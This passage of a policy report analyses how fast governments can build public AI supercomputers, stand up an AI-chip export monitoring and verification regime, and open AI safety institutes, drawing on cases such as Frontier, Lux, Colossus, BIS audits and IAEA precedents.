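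It also matters which procedures a government changes. Britain's investment committee cut the waiting but kept its checks, while the FDA relaxed checks on the tests themselves, and their quality suffered. A government in a hurry has a strong case for cutting waiting times even when its staff are inexperienced. Relaxing checks is riskier, because inexperienced staff make more mistakes and need those checks most. A new inspectorate for AI chips, for example, could safely ask for faster hiring approvals, but would be unwise to skip a trial of its software before ordering companies to use it.

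## Building public computing power for AI

Of the three AI tasks, public compute is the most like an ordinary megaproject, though most of the money pays for factory-made equipment. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cite research that puts chips, servers and other IT equipment at about 80% of a data centre's capital cost. If everything else ran 60% over budget, roughly Flyvbjerg's average for buildings, the total would rise by only

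20% × 60% = 12%

A late building or power line does more harm, because the chips can't run without it.

### The parts of a build

The times below come from different countries and projects, so they show the usual order of magnitude and don't add up to a schedule.

| Part | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | From two weeks for a gas turbine permit in Texas to over two years for a full federal environmental review |
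| Grid connection | About three years in Scotland, five or more in the rest of the UK |
| Large transformers | More than two years on average in North America, and up to five |
| On-site gas power | One to two years, or longer for the largest turbines |
| Building and cooling | 13 to 18 months at fast American sites, including the first power |
| Chips and network | About three months to install 100,000 chips at one private site |
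| Testing and software | About 18 months from delivery to full use for Frontier, a US government machine |
| Staff | Months to recruit, then needed for as long as the machine runs |
| Operating budget | Needed every year, with new chips every three to six years |

Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest part:

time to open = longest of (power, building, chips) + installation and testing

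Suppose a data centre needs 30 months to get power, 18 to put up the building and 12 to get the chips, all starting at the same time, followed by six months of installation and testing. It would open after 36 months. Getting power six months sooner would let it open six months sooner, but getting the chips sooner would make no difference. Power is usually the slowest part on a new site.

Testing takes a long time because AI training splits one calculation across thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so one faulty cable can slow the whole calculation. The densest racks also need liquid cooling, and a leak or a blocked pipe can shut them down.

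Staff and software can lag behind the hardware. In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) reports from a supercomputing conference that public computing centres were struggling with AI agents their users had started running without warning. One study he discusses found that agents called file utilities 49 times as often as human users did, which strains shared storage. Some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared, and nobody he met in scientific computing seemed as ready as industry. Lockwood works for a company that sells data storage, so he has some interest in this conclusion.

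Running costs are easy to underestimate too. At an illustrative price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 100-megawatt centre running all year costs about $61 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the IT equipment loses about seven times the electricity bill in value each year, which here would be roughly $430 million. A government that budgets for building the centre but not for replacement chips would own an outdated machine within a few years.

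### Frontier and Aurora

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has built some of the world's fastest supercomputers at its national laboratories. Its first two exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations per second, had very different histories.

In 2019, the DOE ordered the Frontier supercomputer for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It cost about $600 million. The hardware arrived in 2021 as planned, and Frontier reached exascale speed in May 2022, but it did not open fully to researchers until April 2023.

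Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, went much worse. In 2015 the DOE announced a $200 million machine for 2018. Intel then abandoned the processor at the centre of the design. The DOE replaced the plan with a far more powerful machine, which was to cost over $500 million and arrive in 2021, but Intel delivered the new chips late. Engineers installed the last of them in June 2023, and Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025, more than six years after the first target and at least three after the second. The higher price reflects the much larger second machine, not a cost overrun.

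Neither laboratory had to find a new site or win over new neighbours. Aurora was late mainly because its design relied on chips that didn't exist yet. A government can avoid most of that risk by buying chips already in mass production, though its machine will then be out of date sooner.

### The Genesis Mission after one year

In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to double the productivity of American science within a decade with AI. The executive order that created it compared it to the Manhattan Project. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026), about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support.

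Much of the Genesis Mission consists of research projects, so its $5 billion is not a construction budget. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported 278 projects in July 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reported 297 by October. The federal commitments come to less than 1% of the roughly $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's largest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

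Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft instead allows up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, or 39% of the request, although the two figures don't cover quite the same work. As of late November 2026, neither chamber had settled the matter, and the DOE was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

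Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that its funding was too small for the impact it ought to have. He has also rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission has strong support from the president, but Operation Warp Speed had both presidential support and money from Congress.

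### The Energy Department's new machines

In October 2025 the DOE announced several AI supercomputers within days of each other. It said a new kind of partnership with companies would cut the time to set one up from years to months.

| Machine | AI chips | Announced date | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 | Early 2026 | Running |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 | First half of 2026 | Not yet open |
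| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 | None | Planned |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Not announced | 2028 | Not yet due |

Lux is the first test of the partnership. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) promised it for early 2026, "at record speeds". In July it was still under construction, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. On 16 November it entered the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place. If "early 2026" means by the end of March, Lux was more than seven months late.

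Lux took just under 13 months from announcement to ranking, while Frontier took almost four years from order to full use. The comparison favors Lux, which has about a ninth as many AI chips, uses a chip model AMD was already selling, and went into an existing computing facility. Still, Lux's timeline suggests that governments can add a modest amount of computing power within about a year if they already have a building, a power supply and experienced staff.

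The DOE gave up a lot of capacity in return for AMD's investment. According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Lux, only half of the machine's time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the other half goes to paying partners, including AMD. The government therefore gets the equivalent of about 2,000 chips for its own mission.

The larger machines have made less visible progress. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that construction of Equinox would start immediately, with delivery in the first half of 2026. But when Lux opened in November 2026, Amir's (2026) *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox had missed its delivery date.

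The DOE published neither a cost nor a delivery date for Solstice, and Lockwood notes that it is unclear who will pay for it or where it will be built. In July 2026 Argonne was still asking companies how they might help build a centre with 100,000 chips, the same number as Solstice. Executive Gov's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* reports that replies were due on 21 August and that Nvidia had agreed to supply chips. According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), Argonne wants to largely avoid using taxpayers' money and estimates that it needs at least $6 billion from private investors in the first 18 months. Private money could avoid a fight in Congress, but investors will want a return, probably computing time.

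Discovery carries some of the same risk as Aurora. It is a conventional purchase, and its design relies on AMD processors that were still in development when the DOE announced the system.

Smaller academic machines have fared better. Horizon, a National Science Foundation machine in Texas scheduled for 2026, opened to early users that November (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). In October, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer the foundation also supported, to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026).

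### Britain and the European Union

Britain's fastest AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. The government chose the site in September 2023 and expected the machine to run from summer 2024. A small first phase started that year, and the full machine opened in July 2025. That was about a year late, but less than two years from choosing a site to opening is quick for a public project. The builders used prefabricated data centre modules, which gives some support to Flyvbjerg's argument that repeatable units are easier to deliver.

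Uncertain funding disrupted plans for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the city for an exascale machine costing about £800 million, with installation to begin in 2025. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved the project within a month, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million. Neither permits nor suppliers caused the ten-month gap between the two decisions. The cancellation was a failure of commitment, although a government that inherits an unfunded promise may have good reasons to review it.

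The EU's first exascale supercomputer, JUPITER, is at Jülich in Germany. In 2022 its backers planned to start installing it in 2023. They inaugurated it in September 2025, and it reached exascale that November. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost €500 million, including several years of operation.

The EU's next plan is much larger. In early 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, and it now wants up to five. By June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that same month. By December the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Construction had not started on any gigafactory by June 2026.

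Part of the gap comes from the number of parties that must agree. A gigafactory needs money and approval from the EU, national governments and companies, while OpenAI and its partners could choose one site and start. The Commission can still place smaller orders. In September 2026, it and its partners selected the French company Bull for a €387 million AI supercomputer called LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

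### How private builders compare

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, the best-known example of a quickly built site, in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it had 100,000 chips running after 122 days and added another 100,000 in 92. It saved time by moving into a disused appliance factory and generating much of its power from on-site gas turbines. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers put Colossus at 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and about $7 billion of hardware.

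| Machine | AI chips | Power | Cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 5 MW | £225 million | 22 months from choice of site |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | About 16 MW | €500 million | 39 months from choice of site |
| Frontier | About 37,600 | Over 20 MW | $600 million | 47 months from order |
| Stargate Abilene, first phase | About 100,000 by December 2025 | Over 200 MW | Not disclosed for this phase | 16 months from start of construction |
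| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion (hardware) | 7 months from start of construction |

The table overstates the private advantage in speed. Governments announce their projects early, so the table measures those projects from the choice of site or the order. Companies often negotiate for land and power in secret, and the table measures their projects from the start of construction. But the difference in scale is real. Colossus used more than ten times as much power as Frontier.

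The famous private sites were also built unusually fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, excluding early work on land and planning. Stargate's builders connected their first 147 megawatts in 13 months, and Epoch AI estimates that the first phase was operating about 16 months after construction began. Colt, by contrast, took six years after buying land to open a smaller centre in Mumbai. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that delays are now common enough for the chip company SambaNova to advertise air-cooled racks for existing buildings as a way around them.

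Delay costs a public machine some of its relevance, even if its price doesn't change. In Epoch AI's survey, the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If that continued, a machine that opened a year late would have

2^(−12/9) ≈ 40%

of its planned size relative to the leaders. A centre meant to match a tenth of the leading machine would match only a twenty-fifth. This matters if the government wants to train or test the largest models. It matters much less to a climate scientist whose program would fit on either machine.

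### Limits on the grid

Private builders most often run into trouble getting electricity. In the United States, new power sources took five years on average to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years in 2000–07. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but they cost more to run and pollute the air nearby. GE Vernova, a large manufacturer, has sold out of turbines through 2028. Turbines are also less practical for data centres that need gigawatts.

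The International Energy Agency projects that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency's World Energy Outlook lists delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits on growth, the article reports. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can now supply, and developers will not build all of them.

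Some of the requests in the queue are duplicates, because developers apply for power in several places and build in only one. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay for them. Charging for a place in the queue, or checking applications more strictly, could therefore free capacity without new power lines.

Flexible use could free more grid capacity. According to the International Energy Agency, the American and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if they reduced their demand 1% of the time, or roughly 88 hours a year. Public research machines are well suited to this because engineers can save a training run and resume it the next day, while a company can't easily switch off a chatbot that millions of people are using. A government could offer this flexibility in exchange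 for an earlier grid connection.

Governments also have land with power already attached. France has identified four data centre sites near power stations where connection could be almost immediate, and Britain's AI Growth Zones aim to bring connections forward by up to five years. National laboratories have the same advantage on a smaller scale, as Lux showed.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes and income from selling computing time. In the United States, the centre would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

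| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

A one-year delay costs about 25% more than a doubling of electricity prices. The centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, so a lost year might seem to cost well over $2 billion. The model gives a much smaller figure because most of the income arrives later instead of disappearing. If a delay simply moved the whole stream of value back by a year, the loss would be

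1 − 1/(1 + r)

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. A loss of 5.5%, the model's result, corresponds to a rate of about 5.8%. The actual model is more detailed, but the formula shows why the answer depends on how heavily investors discount the future.

The same study compares ten countries and estimates that a typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates are uncertain, and the one for the Emirates leaves out the effects of the recent war with Iran.

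The model describes a company that sells computing time, so its figures don't transfer directly to a government that gives time away. A public centre that supports ordinary research may lose less from a delay than the model implies. One needed to test next year's AI models could lose nearly all of its value, because those models would be on the market before it opened. The finding about electricity is more likely to apply to both kinds of centre, since chips cost much more than the power to run them. A government that chooses a remote site for its cheap electricity but waits an extra year for a connection is probably making a bad trade.

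### Owning and renting

Renting from a cloud company avoids construction altogether. It isn't always cheaper, because a buyer who keeps the chips busy spreads their price over many hours. The share of the time that a government must use a machine for owning to be worthwhile is

break-even use = (purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly rent at full use

Take an invented cluster of 10,000 chips that costs $400 million, lasts four years and needs $30 million a year to run. Renting as many chips for $2.50 an hour each would cost $219 million for a full year. The break-even point is

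(400 ÷ 4 + 30) ÷ 219 ≈ 59%

If the chips last only three years, it rises to 75%. A national research machine with a long queue of users could exceed either figure. A safety institute that needs thousands of chips for a few weeks before each major release probably wouldn't, so it would save money by renting.

Renting computing power also leaves a government dependent on its supplier, so the choice involves more than price. The supplier could raise its prices or give scarce chips to a bigger customer. If the machines are abroad, a foreign government could restrict access during a dispute. A contract can protect against some of these risks, but if the supplier breaks it, a country with no machines of its own has few alternatives.

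As a middle course, some governments want companies to build data centres on their soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host country can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to work with local firms. The host still doesn't control the models that run there. Public ownership gives more control but doesn't end dependence on foreign technology. JUPITER, a publicly owned supercomputer in Germany, runs on American-designed chips. France has renationalised Bull, the supplier of LUMI-AI. This gives Europe more influence over who assembles its supercomputers, but not over who designs their processors.

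The Genesis Mission also relies on donated computing. Microsoft has promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, and $20 million of engineering and other support. Google is giving $40 million in credits and AI use. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an executive at a consulting firm who expects revenue to follow such investments. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to put $1 billion into American science over five years and to place its hardware and software in national laboratories. Donations get researchers started quickly, but they can also create lock-in, since a laboratory that writes its programs for one company's tools will find it expensive to switch when the free credits run out.

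Depending on cloud companies is most awkward for a government that has to judge AI companies. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also develop AI models. If a safety institute tested a company's models on that company's servers, the company might be able to see which dangers the institute was looking for and how. Encryption and strict contracts reduce that risk, but a machine the institute controls reduces it further. The machine could be far smaller than Colossus, because testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. A few thousand chips might fit in an existing public facility with spare power, and the institute could rent extra capacity for less sensitive work.

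## Building a regime to monitor AI chips and training

A monitoring regime needs far less construction than a public data centre, so the hard parts are law, software, hiring and diplomacy. No country runs a complete regime. The closest working system is the American export controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

### The parts of the regime

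The regime starts with a legal duty to report. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after learning that it will. A US executive order of October 2023 set a similar duty at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Officials then need a register that shows who owns which chips and where they are. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever anyone exports a controlled AI chip or transfers its ownership. A register also helps officials to check reports about training, because the number of chips at a site limits what a company can train there:

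operations = chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed. A site with 20,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, while one with 100,000 would need 29.

Technical checks can show whether a chip is where the register puts it. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so

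greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server's ping within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by a Georgetown University research group, concludes that a central ping system, backed by physical inspections, would be the most robust and feasible way to track chips. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. A location check can't show what the chip is computing. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes metering, which could detect forbidden uses without revealing a company's data, but mechanisms beyond location checks may need years of research before they are secure.

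Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *d* of the chips on a site's list is missing, and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, inspectors who pick 45 chips at random from its inventory and look for them have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the inventory lists 5,000 chips or 100,000. The number of inspectors a regime needs therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

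Analysts decide where to send inspectors by comparing companies' reports with chip makers' sales, customs records and electricity use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests using pings as the first check and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Finally, someone has to respond to violations, for example with fines, prosecutions or a ban on further purchases.

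| Part | Exists today | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | EU notice of large training runs; US export licences | US notice of training runs and of chip resales |
| Register | Separate company and export records | One official register of chips and data centres |
| Technical checks | Tracking software from the chip company Nvidia | Compulsory location checks; secure checks on use |
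| Inspectors | A few dozen US officials abroad | A permanent inspectorate for data centres |
| Analysis | US export analysts | A shared international centre |
| Response | US fines, prosecutions and trade restrictions | Penalties agreed between countries |

### The capacity of the export control agency

BIS licenses exports of chips and anything else with both civilian and military uses, from radar to firearms. It processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, 53% more than in 2013, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The unit that handles them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so applications per position rose from about 114 to 174. The enforcement unit grew by 44%, and checks on foreign buyers rose by 46%, to 1,509 a year.

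Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table compares fiscal year 2026 with the administration's request for 2027. The whole-agency figures come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the rest come from Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
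|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit, budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit, positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not provide the full amount. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025)), and Congress provided a little over three-quarters of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Kessler's figures partly support this, since penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But one settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials accounts for $252 million of recent penalties, so income from fines could vary a lot from year to year.

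Even with the money, BIS would have to hire the people. It had only 11 export control officers abroad in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If Kessler's 25 officials hold the same kind of post, the agency added 14 in 19 months. At that pace, adding another 40 would take about four and a half years. The request also includes 290 more agents and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. BIS may have to compete with AI companies for the engineers. It also has no long-term workforce plan. It made one in 2016, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had since left.

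### What auditors found

BIS officers visit some buyers after shipment to check whether the goods are there and being used properly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined these visits in China and Hong Kong. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of 1.79 million exports for a visit, or about one in 10,000. This rate understates how closely BIS could watch AI chips, because most exports are of little concern and one visit to a data centre could cover thousands of chips.

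The auditors' findings on follow-up are more worrying. Of 642 checks that BIS approved between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but staff had not closed the files on time, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the Chinese companies to a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to open the records one by one to find them.

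Hiring more inspectors would not fix this, and could lengthen the queue of unread results. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations, but it plans to replace its IT systems rather than add automatic alerts to the current ones. A month earlier, the same audit office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS also needed to strengthen its checks on buyers in its work on Russia and Belarus.

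Poor systems also slow work between departments. Officials from the Defence, Energy and State departments help BIS review licences, but the relevant files are spread across several classified and unclassified systems. According to GAO, officials have sometimes recommended rejecting an application only because a formal dispute would give them access to all the information.

Some of the weakness may reflect a lack of will rather than a lack of capacity. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling and describe "chaos" and micromanagement. If they are right, a larger budget would solve only part of the problem.

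### The rule on remote access

Export controls originally followed the physical chip, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. For Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, this is about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

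12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Sites that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes in use, so it applies even if a data centre's chips arrived for another purpose. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so BIS could receive many applications by mid-February. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

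The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act quickly because Congress has exempted export controls from most rulemaking steps. It filed the text of its new rule on 16 November 2026, put it into force three days later and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. But the decision to act took much longer. The administration promised in May 2025 to replace a worldwide licensing scheme from that January, and the rule that formally ends most of the scheme came 18 months later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS has to enforce a rule it did not draft.

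The rule gives suppliers a reason to find out who uses their chips, but it doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

### Bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on where exported AI chips are. By July 2026, lawmakers were adding it and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). That was the last approval they needed to join the bill, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, the combined bill was not yet law.

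Companies disagree about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia, one of the association's members, privately told him it could carry them out. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing.

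Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking chips voluntarily. On 30 November it announced a larger export control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track their processors for American audits. This requirement could start sooner than a legal mandate, but it covers only Nvidia's customers, and the company could change the terms.

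The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department, which could choose pings, inspections or statements from the companies. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. A regime that relied on scheduled visits and companies' own statements would be quicker to set up but give much weaker assurance.

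### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards, to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. Small-scale inspections began in the early 1960s and at first covered only particular reactors and materials.

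The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's board approved the terms for comprehensive agreements on these checks in 1971, and the first agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972. The agency could move this fast because it already had staff and the reactors already existed.

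Making the system thorough took much longer. In practice, inspectors concentrated on material governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme. The board responded in May 1997, 40 years after the agency's founding and 25 years after the first comprehensive agreement, with the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

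The nuclear test ban shows how long it can take to set up monitoring equipment. Countries negotiated the treaty between January 1994 and September 1996, when it opened for signature. Scientists had been preparing since 1976 and had already run international trials of seismic data exchange, which probably shortened the talks. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, as well as radioactive particles and gases.

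| Year | Facilities certified, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| 1996 | None |
| 2000 | The first few |
| 2009 | About 250 |
| 2021 | About 300 |

Construction was slow partly because the stations are spread across some 90 countries, many in remote places. But the network was useful long before it was complete. In October 2006, more than 20 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not. Until they do, nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspections.

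Building trust takes time beyond what negotiation and construction require. Japan accepted the Additional Protocol in December 1999, but the IAEA did not conclude that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2004. Inspectors needed those years to compare records, visit sites and resolve questions, even though Japan was cooperative and had an excellent record.

A country under inspection would also need to trust that the equipment used to check its AI isn't spying on it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips after American lawmakers called for location tracking. The United States can make location checks a condition of sale without China's consent, but it has less leverage once the chips have arrived. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that controls on chips in China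 depend more on how credibly the United States can audit them there than on how strict they look on paper.

### How long AI verification might take

Most estimates cover only location checks, and they differ mainly in how much of the hardware they assume must change. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a dispute over the deadline in the bill. Critics said major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, responded that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed to sign replies.

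| Estimate or deadline | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, original deadline | 180 days after enactment | Existing chips can support the checks |
| IAPS, as Transformer reports | Perhaps six months | A software update can turn on existing features |
| House committee text, March 2026 | Up to one year after enactment | Commerce may choose from several methods |
| Critics of the 180-day deadline | Two to three years | Manufacturers must redesign their chips |
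| Secure checks beyond location, as rebuilding.tech describes | Possibly years | Researchers still have to develop them |

The shorter estimates look plausible for a first version, since Nvidia's statements to Foster and its new tracking requirement suggest that the features exist. But those estimates don't include the time to set up servers around the world, investigate false alarms or hire people to follow up leads. CSET recommends letting companies test different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one, which would improve the system but take longer.

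An international agreement that also limits training would take longer. As a rough illustration, suppose negotiation takes three years, as the test ban did, secure equipment takes another three and trust takes four, as it did in Japan. One after another, these stages would last

3 + 3 + 4 = 10 years

If engineers developed the equipment during the talks, the total would fall to seven years. More money might shorten development, but it would do less to speed up negotiations or build trust. Governments that feared an imminent danger might finish sooner than estimated by negotiating in months and accepting weaker assurance. The estimate could also be too short, because talks can fail. Even seven years would be far too slow if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right.

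### Which causes of delay apply

Construction permits and local opposition would hardly affect a monitoring regime, but a domestic duty to report would still need a law or a formal rule.

The register and the case system carry the usual risk of public IT projects, a small chance of an enormous overrun. A House bill would require BIS to replace its main systems with a single one, according to Congress Docket. That system would connect many functions at once, so problems in one could spread to others. A simple register of new chip sales would be a smaller project that BIS could start while the larger replacement continued.

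Staffing is the more certain constraint. The agency wants to more than double its enforcement positions, and it would need people who understand data centres as well as people who can investigate smuggling. Coordination adds delay, because customs services, other departments and foreign governments each hold part of the information.

AI chips are in some ways easier to monitor than most other goods. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few firms, led by Nvidia, design them. A register could therefore start with the records of a handful of companies. The largest data centres are also hard to overlook. A site like xAI's Colossus draws as much power as a city, and its buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Inspectors would still have to go inside, or rely on technical checks, to learn what the chips are doing.

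Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, but its range is wide. At the upper end, smuggled chips provided most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A new register would therefore start with a gap, which would shrink as a share of the total as companies bought more chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips from before the register would account for half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

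## Setting up safety institutes and AI regulators

A safety institute needs even less equipment than a chip register, and a government can open one within months. The British and American institutes took about a year after opening to publish their first tests of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Gaining the legal power to act on such tests has taken longer, and only the EU's body, of the three described below, has that power.

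| Body | Opening an office | Expertise to test frontier models | Legal power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced April 2023; institute from November 2023 | First results in May 2024 | None; it tests by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Announced November 2023; first director February 2024 | First results in November 2024 | None of its own; three bills in Congress |
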